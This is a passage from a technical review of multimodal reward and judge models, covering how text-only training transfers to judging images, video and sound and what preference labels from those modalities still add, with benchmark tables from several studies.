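Ko and colleagues draw an analogy with multilingual models that suggests how reasoning learned from text could carry over. Training such a model on a task in English, for example, often improves its performance on the same task in Korean, presumably because the two languages share a representation inside the model.

Suppose a judge has learned from text to check whether the details in an answer match those in a passage. If a photograph of a park bench produces vectors much like those of the words "park bench", the judge can check an answer against the photograph in the same way.

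A little mathematics shows how similar the vectors need to be. Training on text passes vectors h₁, h₂, … through each weight matrix in the backbone, and one step of plain gradient descent changes that matrix by

Δ = −η Σ gᵢ hᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the error signal for token i and η is the step size. When an image vector v later passes through the matrix, the change adds

Δv = −η Σ gᵢ (hᵢ · v).

The product hᵢ · v is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. Training on text therefore changes how the model processes an image vector only to the extent that the vector overlaps with text vectors. This rule is approximate because most developers use optimisers that rescale the training steps. It helps explain why transfer and damage tend to occur together, since the overlap that lets a new skill carry over to images also lets text training disturb how the model processes them.

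The analogy with languages works better for reasoning than for perception. An English sentence and its Korean translation contain nearly the same information, whereas a caption leaves out most of a photograph. A judge could learn from text how to compare answers well and still be no better at noticing blur or odd intonation, or at counting the chairs in a room.

### Do images and words share a space?

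In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that most image vectors lie close to the vectors of words that fit the image. They ran about three million captions through each language model and stored the vector of every word in its context. For each sampled image patch, they looked up the five nearest words, and GPT-5 judged whether any of them fitted the image. Across 15 models and all the layers they tested, 68% of the image vectors had at least one fitting word. In nine of the models, the researchers had trained only the layer connecting the vision encoder to the language model, so the language model had never adapted to images. Three of those nine used a vision encoder trained without any text.

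The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, summarised in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), may explain why reasoning learned from text might carry over. The hypothesis holds that vision and language models come to organise their representations in similar ways as they get larger, even when trained separately. A simple connecting layer could then be enough to align those representations.

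However, the 68% comes from a generous test, in which a word counted even if it named something elsewhere in the image or a related idea that wasn't visible. An image vector close to the word "clocks" may help a judge recognise a clock, but not help it check an answer about what time the clock shows.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the vector of a word in Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, and adjusted a grey image until its vectors pointed the same way. They then told GPT-5 the category, such as animals or seasons, and asked what the image showed. Even when they matched vectors at the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons. Without the category, only the animals were reliably recognisable. Failures are hard to interpret because the method may miss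 a match that exists.

How developers join the encoder to the backbone also matters. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compared three designs. When image vectors entered the context alongside the words, as they do in Qwen2.5-VL, they converged with the text vectors over the layers. In the two designs that supplied image information layer by layer, the image and text vectors stayed separate. A text-trained judge built on either of those two designs might therefore gain less from its text training.

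Other experiments suggest that the overlap is partial. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) studied PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. They copied image vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then did the same with text vectors. The divergence was 0.20 for image vectors and 34.23 for text vectors, where 0 means no change. The model evidently keeps changing the text vectors from layer to layer, but leaves the image vectors almost unchanged until the last layers use them.

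This is compatible with *LatentLens*, which found that image vectors entering the backbone were most similar to text vectors from its middle layers. The vision encoder has already done much of the processing by then. But if text training improves how the early layers process words, that may help little with images. PaliGemma-3B is also small, and the pattern may be weaker in larger models.

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of behaviour. It replaced some of the words in written exam questions, such as "cards" or "gas tank", with pictures of the same things. A model with a fully shared space would do equally well on both versions. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points, with an average drop of 19.6.

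Unclear pictures may explain some of this loss. Two people identified about 90% of the concepts correctly, and a typical question contained four or five pictures, so a fair number of questions probably included an unclear one. But the researchers kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could still answer from captions of the pictures.

Hua and colleagues also replaced the words with pictures of the written words, and performance fell much less than it did with natural images. Most of the difficulty therefore came from recognising natural images rather than from reasoning with image vectors. This is encouraging for transfer because it suggests that a model can reason much as usual once it has recognised what a picture shows.

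Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, while the others lost 25.5. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't reliably reduce their loss, so the training may matter, though reasoning models also differ from the others in many other ways. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models are far less likely to reason step by step when the same text is shown as an image, and that training on text-mode reasoning paired with images closes the gap. Flex-VL-7B is less prone to this problem because its program starts every reply with an explanation.

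### Removing the direction that separates images from words

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested whether models use something they learned from images when they reason about text. They averaged a model's text vectors and its image vectors, and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖.

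They then gave the model text-only questions and removed this direction from its internal vectors as it worked:

h ← h − α(h · v)v.

Setting α = 1 removes all of h's component along v. In Chameleon-7B, a model with one vocabulary for text and image tokens, removing this direction at a single layer lowered accuracy on written navigation problems by 27.6 points but raised accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions by 5.6 points. Removing random directions had no comparable effect.

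The same direction barely affected LLaMA-7B, a matching text-only model, which lost 2.0 points on navigation. Training on images apparently gave Chameleon-7B a structure that it then used for spatial problems in text.

The Qwen models behaved differently. The researchers took a direction from Qwen2.5-VL and removed it from Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained only on text. Performance then fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on logic tasks, so the text model already had part of the structure before any training on images. Since Flex-VL-7B is built on Qwen2.5-VL, this is some reason to think that it uses shared mechanisms to reason about space in words and in pictures.

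This is only indirect evidence for text-trained judges. Zhang and colleagues tested no image questions, and they studied how learning from images affects text performance, whereas Flex-VL-7B depends on text training carrying over to images. Removing a direction can show that a model needs it, but not that further text training would improve the model's use of images. The damage also sometimes extended beyond spatial problems. In BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, the intervention lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 53.6 points.

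### Text-only training improves answers about images

Three groups have trained multimodal models on text and tested them on problems that involve images, video or sound. They measured how well the models answer questions, not how well the models judge other models' answers, so the results apply to judges only by analogy.

In *X-Reasoner*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model Ko and colleagues used. They first trained it to imitate 114,000 long solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for problems in mathematics, science and coding. They then used reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Neither stage used images.

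The table shows results on two sets of university-level exam questions (MMMU and MMMU-Pro) and two sets of mathematics problems with pictures.

| Accuracy in % | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | X-Reasoner | Gain | Gain without text-solvable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 53.0 | 56.4 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.7 | 43.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| MathVista | 62.8 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| MathVision | 25.0 | 29.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

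On three of the four benchmarks, X-Reasoner also beat similar-sized models trained on reasoning about images. On the fourth, MathVision, one of those models scored 0.3 points higher.

For the last column, Liu and colleagues ran both models without images and removed any question that a model answered correctly all three times. The gains shrank but didn't disappear. Weighting them by the number of questions suggests that about half of the extra correct answers came from the remaining questions, assuming the two sets of scores come from comparable runs. The filter is imperfect because it kept questions that a model could answer from the text two times out of three. Even so, text training seems to have improved answers that depend on an image.

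Imitation and reinforcement learning contributed about equally to the gains. On MMMU-Pro, the untrained model scored 38.3% in this comparison. Imitation alone raised the score to 40.4%, reinforcement learning alone to 40.6%, and both together to 42.5%. But imitation also made the model recheck its work endlessly in about 17% of its replies to two sets of medical text questions, until the researchers forced it to stop and answer.

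### Skills that failed when the problem became a picture

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, reported a much less favourable result with the same family of models. They wrote simple problems in two versions, one described in words and the other drawn. One task was to add up the areas of several shapes, and the other was to state the position of the shape nearest to a given one on a grid. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 text examples of each task and tested it on both versions.

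After imitation training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 99.8% of the grid problems when they were presented in words, but 4.2% when the same problems were presented as pictures. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 99.2% and 4.8%. On area problems presented as pictures, the two models scored 16.2% and 13%.

Reinforcement learning on the same text did slightly better. The larger model reached 28.0% on areas shown as pictures, but only 5.2% on the grid. The smaller model reached 6.2% on the grid. Neither grid score was much above the untrained model's.

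These grid scores are close to what random guessing would produce. The grids ranged from 3 by 3 to 10 by 10, and if every size was equally common, picking a cell at random would be right about 3.7% of the time. The models evidently could not tell where the shapes were in the picture, so they had nothing to apply the procedure to. The result is strong evidence that text training doesn't give a model perception it lacks, but weak evidence about whether a procedure transfers when the model can read the picture.

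The smaller model reached 49.6% on the drawn grids after reinforcement learning with pictures alone, and 64.4% when it had learned the problem from text first. Text training can therefore help once a model has some way of reading the image.

Imitation also failed in a text-only test. Li and colleagues combined the two tasks, asking for the total area of a shape and its nearest neighbour. The untrained larger model solved 46.4% of these combined problems. After imitating solutions to the separate tasks, it solved 2.2%, while reinforcement learning on those tasks raised its score to 81.2%. Imitation may therefore transfer poorly partly because the model learns a fixed pattern too closely, whatever the modality.

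That could also explain why imitation worked better in *X-Reasoner*. Its training problems were far more varied, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating one or two templates. The thousand explanations used to train Flex-VL-7B also cover many kinds of question, though they all follow the same routine of comparing or scoring answers.

Another likely advantage of reinforcement learning is that it usually requires smaller changes to the model than imitation does. Imitation trains the model to reproduce another model's wording, even where it would naturally write something else, whereas reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful attempts more probable. This difference matters less for Flex-VL-7B because its teacher had a closely related backbone.

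### Better reasoning and slightly worse perception

Cheng and colleagues provide the fullest comparison, using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the base model of Flex-Omni-7B. They first showed that recognising facts and combining them are separate difficulties. Nine models answered about 4,000 simple questions on videos with sound and were right 94.7% of the time. The researchers then wrote harder questions by combining facts only from questions that all nine had answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 64.1% when a question joined two facts and 62.3% when it joined three. Judges that can read a detail in an image but don't use it in their verdict show a similar pattern.

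Cheng and colleagues trained a model on written scripts of videos, which describe what happens and what can be heard, along with multiple-choice questions about them. The model first imitated worked answers and then trained with GRPO. For comparison, they trained another copy in the same two stages with actual video and sound, using the same questions in the reinforcement stage.

| Average score | Reasoning (nine scores) | Perception (seven scores) |
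|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 39.8 | 77.4 |
| Imitation on text | 39.9 | 73.4 |
| Imitation and reinforcement on text | 49.4 | 76.4 |
| Imitation on video and sound | 42.3 | 80.5 |
| Imitation and reinforcement on video and sound | 47.4 | 79.1 |
| Both text stages, then a short stage with video and sound | 48.5 | 78.5 |

Text training improved all nine reasoning scores. It beat training on video and sound by 2.0 points on average and took less than half the computing time. The largest gain, 23 points, came on a test in which another AI model grades written replies, so better writing may have contributed to it. Without that test, the average still rises from 37.7 to 45.6, but the lead over training on video and sound shrinks to 1.0 point.

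The scripts came from real videos, so people or models had already described the relevant sights and sounds. To remove this dependence, the researchers had a text-only model write scripts and questions about fictional scenes. Training on these raised the reasoning average to 47.5, nearly as much as training on the scripts from real videos, so a developer can get most of the benefit without any recordings.

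Almost all of the gain came from reinforcement learning. After imitation alone, the reasoning average rose by only 0.1 points, with five scores up and four down. The choice of text made some difference, as imitating general reasoning, such as solutions to mathematics problems, raised the average to 42.9, closer to the modest success of imitation in *X-Reasoner*. In the larger Qwen3-Omni-30B, imitation alone added 2.6 points, but this came from a single score that rose by 27 points, while the other eight fell by about half a point on average.

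All seven perception scores fell after the full text training, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. They measure, for example, whether a model can answer simple questions about music videos and whether it invents sounds to match a picture. The losses are small, and the seven scores aren't independent, since three come from one benchmark and two from different versions of another. But training on video and sound raised all seven, so the difference between the two kinds of training is probably real.

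The loss was larger after imitation alone, at 4.0 points. Reinforcement learning, which also used no pictures or sound, then recovered about three-quarters of it. Most of the loss can't have been permanent damage to perception, because training on text alone could hardly have repaired that. Imitation may instead have disturbed how the model uses what it perceives, or just how it answers short factual questions. Cheng and colleagues kept the encoders and connecting layers fixed, so any damage had to be in the backbone.

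The short final stage used reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the usual amount of video and sound. It raised perception above its original level but lowered reasoning by 0.9 points. Imitating a very small set of audio-visual examples restored perception equally well but lowered reasoning by 2.0 points.

Perception can suffer even when training includes images. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems, some with images and some without. The model's results on visual mathematics improved, but its score on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, fell by 1.6%. Adding training on perception more than made up for the loss. Rewarding only reasoning may therefore weaken perception, whether or not the problems include images.

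### Can perception and reasoning be trained separately?

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights could improve reasoning without affecting perception, or the reverse. They used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and two sets of questions about videos. Simple questions measured perception, and questions that combined two or three facts measured reasoning. For each set, they calculated the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. A small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

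If g_R is the gradient for reasoning and g_P the gradient for perception, the part of g_R that has no overlap with g_P is

r = g_R − (g_R · g_P / ‖g_P‖²) g_P.

A small step against r should improve reasoning and leave perception almost unchanged. The researchers compared this step with an ordinary step of the same length, then ran the same comparison for perception. They measured the effects on video questions that they hadn't used to calculate the gradients.

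| Step | Fall in reasoning loss | Fall in perception loss |
|---|---|---|
| Towards better reasoning | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| The same, with the overlap removed | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Towards better perception | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| The same, with the overlap removed | 0.4% | 2.7% |

With the overlap removed, the step towards reasoning kept 82% of its benefit and had almost no effect on perception. The step towards perception kept 74% of its benefit. So the two abilities depend on partly different changes to the weights.

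Any two sets of questions might give a similar result, so the researchers also split the perception questions into random halves and tried to separate one half from the other. They estimated that a step for one half, with the overlap removed, would keep only 57–61% of its benefit to that half and still give the other half 54–59% of the usual benefit. This would be expected if both halves test the same ability.

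An ordinary step towards better reasoning also improved perception, and one towards better perception improved reasoning by a larger percentage than it improved perception. The two gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Some of this overlap may come from the shared multiple-choice format. Either way, improving reasoning doesn't have to make perception worse.

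However, the reasoning questions in this test came with their videos. The researchers didn't calculate the gradient for text-only training, and that gradient may point in a less helpful direction. They also measured only single small steps from the starting point, whereas real training takes many steps and can end up somewhere quite different.

### What to expect of judges trained by imitation

Flex-VL-7B and Flex-Omni-7B were trained only to imitate explanations, with no reinforcement stage of their own. In the studies of problem solving, imitation training on text raised related models' scores on images, video and sound by 0 to 3 points on average. Ko and colleagues report a much larger gain on image pairs, 23 points. Judging may be easier to learn than problem solving, but the difference is another reason to suspect that much of the 23-point gain came from the verdict format.

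The judges' perception should suffer only slightly, because they train on little text. A thousand explanations and their prompts probably amount to one or two million tokens, compared with about 43 million in Cheng and colleagues' imitation stage. Flex-VL-7B's score for reading text in pictures barely changed, which is consistent with a small loss, but Ko and colleagues saw a decline when they trained on more text, which would be consistent with a larger one.

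Judging written answers also differs from solving a drawn grid problem because the answers already describe much of the image. The judge can apply its routine to those descriptions even when it reads the image poorly, so transfer should look much better on these tasks than in Li and colleagues' experiment. But relying on the descriptions is also how Flex-VL-7B came to approve the wrong figures for Nobel Prize winners.

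When the judge compares two images or two sounds, text training should help most if the base model can already describe how they differ. Flex-Omni-7B's poor results on synthetic voices would fit this pattern if its base model can't describe the differences between those voices.

In Zou and colleagues' example, describing the image first corrected the verdict on the laptop. Describing images first has mixed effects on problem solving. In Li and colleagues' study, adding a description step to reinforcement learning with pictures raised the larger model's score on area problems from 74.6% to 87.4% but lowered its score on combined problems from 31.2% to 28.0%.

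Developers could also train a judge with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, still using only text. JudgeLRM's reward requires only GPT-4's scores for written answers, so they could use it unchanged to train Qwen2.5-VL. If Cheng and colleagues' results hold for judging, the resulting judge should reason better about images than Flex-VL-7B and lose less of its perceptual ability.

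## What do preference labels from the target modality still add?

Preference labels on images and videos still add a lot when a judge compares generated images or videos, or looks for invented details in a written answer. For most other written answers, labels on text teach a judge most of what it needs. Image labels also teach a judge which pictures people like, though this can make it worse at checking what a picture shows.

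### Adding labelled images after text training

Reinforcement learning on text labels was the first stage in training one strong image and video judge. Wang and colleagues, who developed MSRL, trained the judge in three stages, starting from InternVL3.5-8B, an open multimodal model.

The text stage first trained the model to imitate 40,000 written explanations of verdicts on text. It then trained the model with GRPO on 400,000 text preference labels, giving one point for following the format and another for naming the right winner. The vision encoder stayed fixed.

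The caption stage used about 19,000 labelled comparisons involving images or videos, with GPT-5's descriptions in place of the pictures. The researchers also had the judge write several verdicts with explanations from each caption. They kept one well-formed explanation that agreed with the majority verdict, then trained the model to write both the caption and the explanation from the picture itself.

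In the picture stage, the model practised on about 20,000 labelled comparisons with the real images and videos.

| Accuracy on VL-RewardBench in % | General | Invented details | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and video labels only | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| All three stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without the captioned comparisons | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
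| Without the picture stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

Leaving out the text stage lowered the score by 7.1 points, and leaving out the picture stage lowered it by 3.3. But the picture stage used only about a twentieth as many labels, so by this crude measure each image or video label contributed roughly ten times as much as a text label. Wang and colleagues also found that 5,000 labelled pictures in the last stage gave much of the benefit of 20,000.

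The gain of 9.3 points, from 66.6% to 75.9%, probably overstates what the text labels contributed. The model in the first row seems to have learned to output the winner without an explanation, so some of the gain may come from reasoning and reinforcement learning. The general category also counts for a third of the average but contains only about 15% of the pairs. Weighting every pair equally reduces the gain to about 6.4 points.

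The judge that scored 72.6% in the last row was trained on captioned comparisons whose labels come from image and video datasets, and it had already been trained to describe the real pictures, so its score isn't that of a text-trained judge. The published tables include no judge trained on text labels alone, and the experiments that vary the amount of text still end with training on 5,000 or 20,000 labelled pictures.

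Wang and colleagues also tested the judge from the caption stage on a version of VL-RewardBench with GPT-5's descriptions in place of the images. It scored 75.5%, almost the same as the finished judge scored with the images. In the earlier experiment, a text-only judge did worse than guessing when it read captions from a model other than GPT-5. Good descriptions can evidently replace the images on this benchmark, so much of what the picture stage adds may be the ability to extract from an image what GPT-5 would have described.

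On GenAI-Bench, the three-stage judge chose the better generated image 75.7% of the time and the better generated video 81.4% of the time. The model trained only on image and video labels did so 70.2% and 68.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues didn't remove the stages one by one for these tasks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from text.

### A judge with text labels only

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing comparison by training copies of MiniCPM-o-2.6, a small model that accepts images, video and sound, on different parts of a collection of 317,000 preference labels. Each copy learned to output only a score, using the Bradley–Terry loss, while its encoders stayed fixed. Three annotators labelled the 3,725 test pairs and wrote down the criterion for each comparison.

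There were about 74,000 text labels, 161,000 labels on written answers about images, and 82,000 labels on generated images and videos. The first column of scores in the table is the expected score from choosing by coin toss and never declaring a tie, calculated from the share of ties in each task.

| Accuracy in %, ties included | Coin toss | Text labels | Labels on answers about images | Labels on generated images and videos | All labels |
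|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to text questions | 44 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 52.3 | 75.3 |
| Answers about images | 41 | 54.7 | 59.6 | 45.8 | 60.2 |
| Answers about videos | 43 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 51.5 | 68.9 |
| Answers about sound | 47 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 70.6 |
| Generated images | 43 | 45.4 | 41.5 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| Generated videos | 44 | 43.9 | 48.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Generated sounds | 48 | 56.0 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
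| Generated 3D shapes | 44 | 49.7 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Edited images | 45 | 54.2 | 56.3 | 60.3 | 59.0 |

When assessing written answers of every kind, the judge trained only on text labels scored within 6 points of the one trained on the full collection. On generated images and videos, it scored near chance, and training on labels for such material added 13 to 21 points. The gap is larger on generation tasks than on understanding tasks because text labels don't train a judge to compare two pictures.

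Flex-VL-7B did better than this on some generated images, perhaps because it writes an explanation and can draw on what its base model could already describe. Here, a new scoring layer had to learn everything from labels, and its training on text labels included no image vectors.

None of the 317,000 labels concern sound, so the results for sound can't show what audio labels would add. The similar scores of 69.8% and 70.6% on answers about recordings show only that image and video labels add almost nothing there. The full collection did help on generated sounds, by 8 points.

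There were no labels on 3D shapes either. Jin and colleagues showed each shape as pictures from several angles, and labels on generated images and videos raised accuracy from about 50% to 68%. A developer who can turn an unusual kind of data into pictures may be able to use labels from a modality that has more of them.

Training a judge on one modality doesn't always help it assess another. The copy of the model trained only on generated images and videos scored 52.3% on text answers, 22 points below the copy trained on text. The judge trained on the combined labels was close to the best on every task, but it also had far more training data than any of the others.

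### Invented details, safety and simple picture questions

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared text and image labels by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of Flex-VL-7B, on one preference dataset at a time. The model output only a score. The table leaves out three datasets that gave poor results overall, two with images and one with text.

| Training data (accuracy in %) | Invented details | Safety | Simple picture questions |
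|---|---|---|---|
| MMPR (images) | 95.5 | 97.7 | 84.0 |
| RLAIF-V (images) | 92.4 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| R1-Reward's data (images) | 78.4 | 38.2 | 84.1 |
| Tulu-3 (text) | 60.4 | 94.7 | 83.0 |
| Olmo-2 (text) | 57.6 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs (text) | 62.6 | 60.2 | 85.8 |
| Several smaller sets (text) | 61.6 | 82.5 | 83.8 |

The first column comes from VL-RewardBench and the other two from Multimodal RewardBench. On simple questions about pictures, text labels worked as well as image labels. On mathematics they worked nearly as well, with scores of 73% to 77%, compared with 75% for MMPR and 79% for R1-Reward's data. No dataset produced a good judge of code.

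Image labels made the clearest difference on invented details. The text-trained judges all scored between 57% and 63%, well above Flex-VL-7B's 43.4%, even though Ko and colleagues had found that training on more than a thousand text explanations did harm. A bare score may be less vulnerable to that harm than a long written explanation, or the much larger number of labels may outweigh it.

The highest scores on invented details may be inflated by overlap between training and test data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V. Models they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on the overlapping pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen the data, but had no lead on the rest. Jin and colleagues' judge, which scored 94.2% on invented details, also learned from RLAIF-V, so its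 score may be inflated too. However, Li and colleagues' own judges, trained on altered image captions with no overlap, still scored 76% to 81%.

The safety scores vary too much within each type of data to show much about modality. Zhang and colleagues credit the safety material in text datasets, but MMPR gave the best result. Li and colleagues' results suggest answer length as the explanation instead. They trained backbones of different sizes with the same recipe, and accuracy on this safety test was 99.8% for the judge with 2 billion parameters and 18.7% for the one with 8 billion. The smaller judge tended to prefer short answers and the larger one long answers. A similar difference in length preference could explain why Flex-VL-7B and Flex-Omni-7B had such different safety scores after training on the same text.

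Zhang and colleagues trained their final judge, BaseReward, on a mixture of the seven datasets in the table, 2.8 million pairs in all. On each of three benchmarks, it beat the best judge trained on a single dataset by only about 1 to 2 points. Mixing helps because no single dataset did well on all three benchmarks. MMPR was best on VL-RewardBench, the text sets on Multimodal RewardBench, and R1-Reward's data on MM-RLHF-RewardBench.

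### Learning people's taste can weaken vision

Text labels contain no information about which of two pictures people find more attractive, and pretraining supplies little of it. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether each picture was a good image of its prompt and used the probability of "Yes" as that picture's score. The model agreed with people's choices between generated images 56.6% of the time, not much better than chance.

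HPSv3, a judge that other researchers built from the same model with about 1.3 million preference pairs, agreed 66.8% of the time. But it had become much worse at checking what a picture shows. Su and colleagues tested this by giving each judge a picture and two descriptions, one of which got an object, colour, position or number wrong.

| Accuracy in % | People's choices between images | Right description of a picture |
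|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 89.4 |
| HPSv3, trained from it on image preferences | 66.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3 model with 2 billion parameters | 55.3 | 85.4 |
| The same, trained on image preferences | 66.3 | 78.4 |
| The same, trained on image preferences and same-picture pairs | 66.3 | 85.3 |

The usual preference label compares two pictures made from the same prompt. If one is sharper and more attractive and also happens to fit the prompt better, a judge can pick the winner from its looks alone. Su and colleagues express this by splitting the score for picture x and prompt c into two parts,

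r(x, c) = looks(x) + fit(x, c),

where the first part doesn't depend on the prompt. Training on two pictures raises the difference between their total scores, so the judge can improve through either part. If the pair instead consists of one picture and two prompts, c₁ and c₂, the looks cancel out:

r(x, c₁) − r(x, c₂) = fit(x, c₁) − fit(x, c₂).

The judge can then improve only by learning which description fits the image. Su and colleagues made about 37,000 such pairs of descriptions from existing datasets, for example by changing a count by one or swapping "left" and "right", and mixed them with 120,000 ordinary image preferences. This restored almost all of the judge's lost visual ability without reducing its agreement with people. However, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 92.2% on one test of positions but fell from 78.9% to 74.5% on another.

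Gentler ways of training on preferences alone didn't solve the problem. When fewer weights were updated, the model kept slightly more of its vision but learned less about people's taste. Blending the trained model with its base model improved neither. Adjusting the model's probability of answering "Yes" preserved most of its vision, but its agreement with people was about 2 points lower.

Training on image preference labels is therefore necessary for judging matters of taste, but it doesn't teach a judge model to recognize what an image contains. A text-trained judge may even be better at checking whether a picture contains four stop signs, because its training never rewarded it for preferring the prettier picture.

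### Labels that need no human judge

Labels from the target modality don't always require people to compare outputs. In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) took questions about images that already had answers, treated each answer as the best, and had a multimodal model write plausible but flawed alternatives. They also used material from a text-only reasoning model to teach the judge to reason. Their 7-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o by 9.9% on VL-RewardBench.

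This method combines text reasoning with images cheaply, but the judge might learn to recognise who wrote a response instead of finding its errors. Li and colleagues showed this risk by training a judge to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The judge scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and chose captions with more invented objects than random selection would.

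Their main method avoids this by altering the original caption. If a caption mentions a red fence, for example, the altered copy might call the fence blue, so both captions have the same author, style and length. Other alterations shuffle or drop sentences, add the end of another caption, or substitute a caption from a different picture. A simple program makes 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds.

The judge itself is tiny. Li and colleagues left Qwen3-VL unchanged, averaged the vectors of the caption's tokens at one of its middle layers, and learned a single list of weights w:

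score = w · (average vector).

With the 2-billion-parameter backbone, this means learning 2,048 numbers. Labelled comparisons served only to choose the layer, but that choice mattered a good deal. In a 4-billion-parameter version, the best layer beat the last one by 5.8 points. The 32-billion-parameter judge scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

The choice of bad examples determines what such a judge learns. In an idealised version of the training, the best possible score for a caption is, apart from a constant factor and a constant,

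log (how common it is among the good examples / how common it is among the bad ones).

Suppose that 90% of captions are accurate, whatever the picture. If the bad examples are captions from other pictures, they are also 90% accurate, so accuracy cancels out and the score measures only whether the topic fits. If each bad example is instead an altered copy that swaps right for wrong, accuracy doesn't cancel, and the correct version scores higher than the wrong one by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Consistent with this, judges trained with only captions from other pictures as bad examples were nearly perfect at telling those captions from the right ones, but did worse than the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench.

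With the backbone frozen, a judge trained on 15,000 altered captions also scored about 3 to 5 points higher on most measures than one trained on 15,000 comparisons from RLAIF-V. But the captions were more than twice as long, so they supplied more text to learn from. Training the whole 2-billion-parameter model on the RLAIF-V comparisons produced a judge that scored higher than the frozen judge on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench.

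### Two judges with the same score

Li and colleagues then sorted the altered captions by whether CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text, could detect the alteration, and trained two judges on separate quarters of them. The judges effectively tied on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, with 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench's pairs with invented details, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%. On its reasoning pairs, the order reversed, with 63.4% and 56.8%.

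An overall score can hide such differences because a judge's strength in one area can offset its weakness in another. A developer who wants to reduce invented details would be better off with the second judge, and one who cares about reasoning would be better off with the first, but neither could tell this from the tied score.

The mismatch was larger when the researchers trained a judge on the outputs of the models it would be used with. Two Qwen3-VL models wrote 16 answers to each question or captioning request, and automatic checks marked them right or wrong. The researchers made 3,462 pairs from these answers and retrained the judge to prefer the right answer in each pair.

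When the retrained judge chose among 16 captions, about 32% of its choices mentioned an absent object, compared with about 37% of the models' ordinary captions. The judges trained on altered captions brought no improvement. But the retrained judge's score on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, and it also did worse on the pairs with invented details.

The improvement is real but limited, since choosing perfectly among the same captions would have lowered the share to about 8%. The same check supplied the labels and measured the result. It covers only a fixed list of objects, so the captions may not have become more accurate in other ways.

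### Choosing a judge as a training reward

Benchmark scores can help predict how well a judge chooses answers. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result in which, among judges that write out their verdicts, VL-RewardBench scores correlated above 0.9 with success at choosing answers to university-level exam questions. But in their own experiments with judges that output only a score, the judge with the higher benchmark score sometimes chose worse. On 500 hard questions about photographs, the 2-billion-parameter judge chose the correct answer 77.6% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter judge 74.0%, although the larger one scored higher on VL-RewardBench.

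Zhang and colleagues compared BaseReward with R1-Reward, a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, by using each to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. R1-Reward had scored 9 points higher than BaseReward on Multimodal RewardBench but about 10 points lower on VL-RewardBench. The researchers also tried a rule that gave a reward of 1 for an exact match with the known answer and 0 otherwise.

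| Trained model's score | Avoiding invented details | Perception | Conversation (win rate) | Mathematics with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.1 | 45.2 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| R1-Reward | 44.9 | 45.5 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 45.4 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| Exact-match rule | 46.3 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| BaseReward and the rule | 47.5 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

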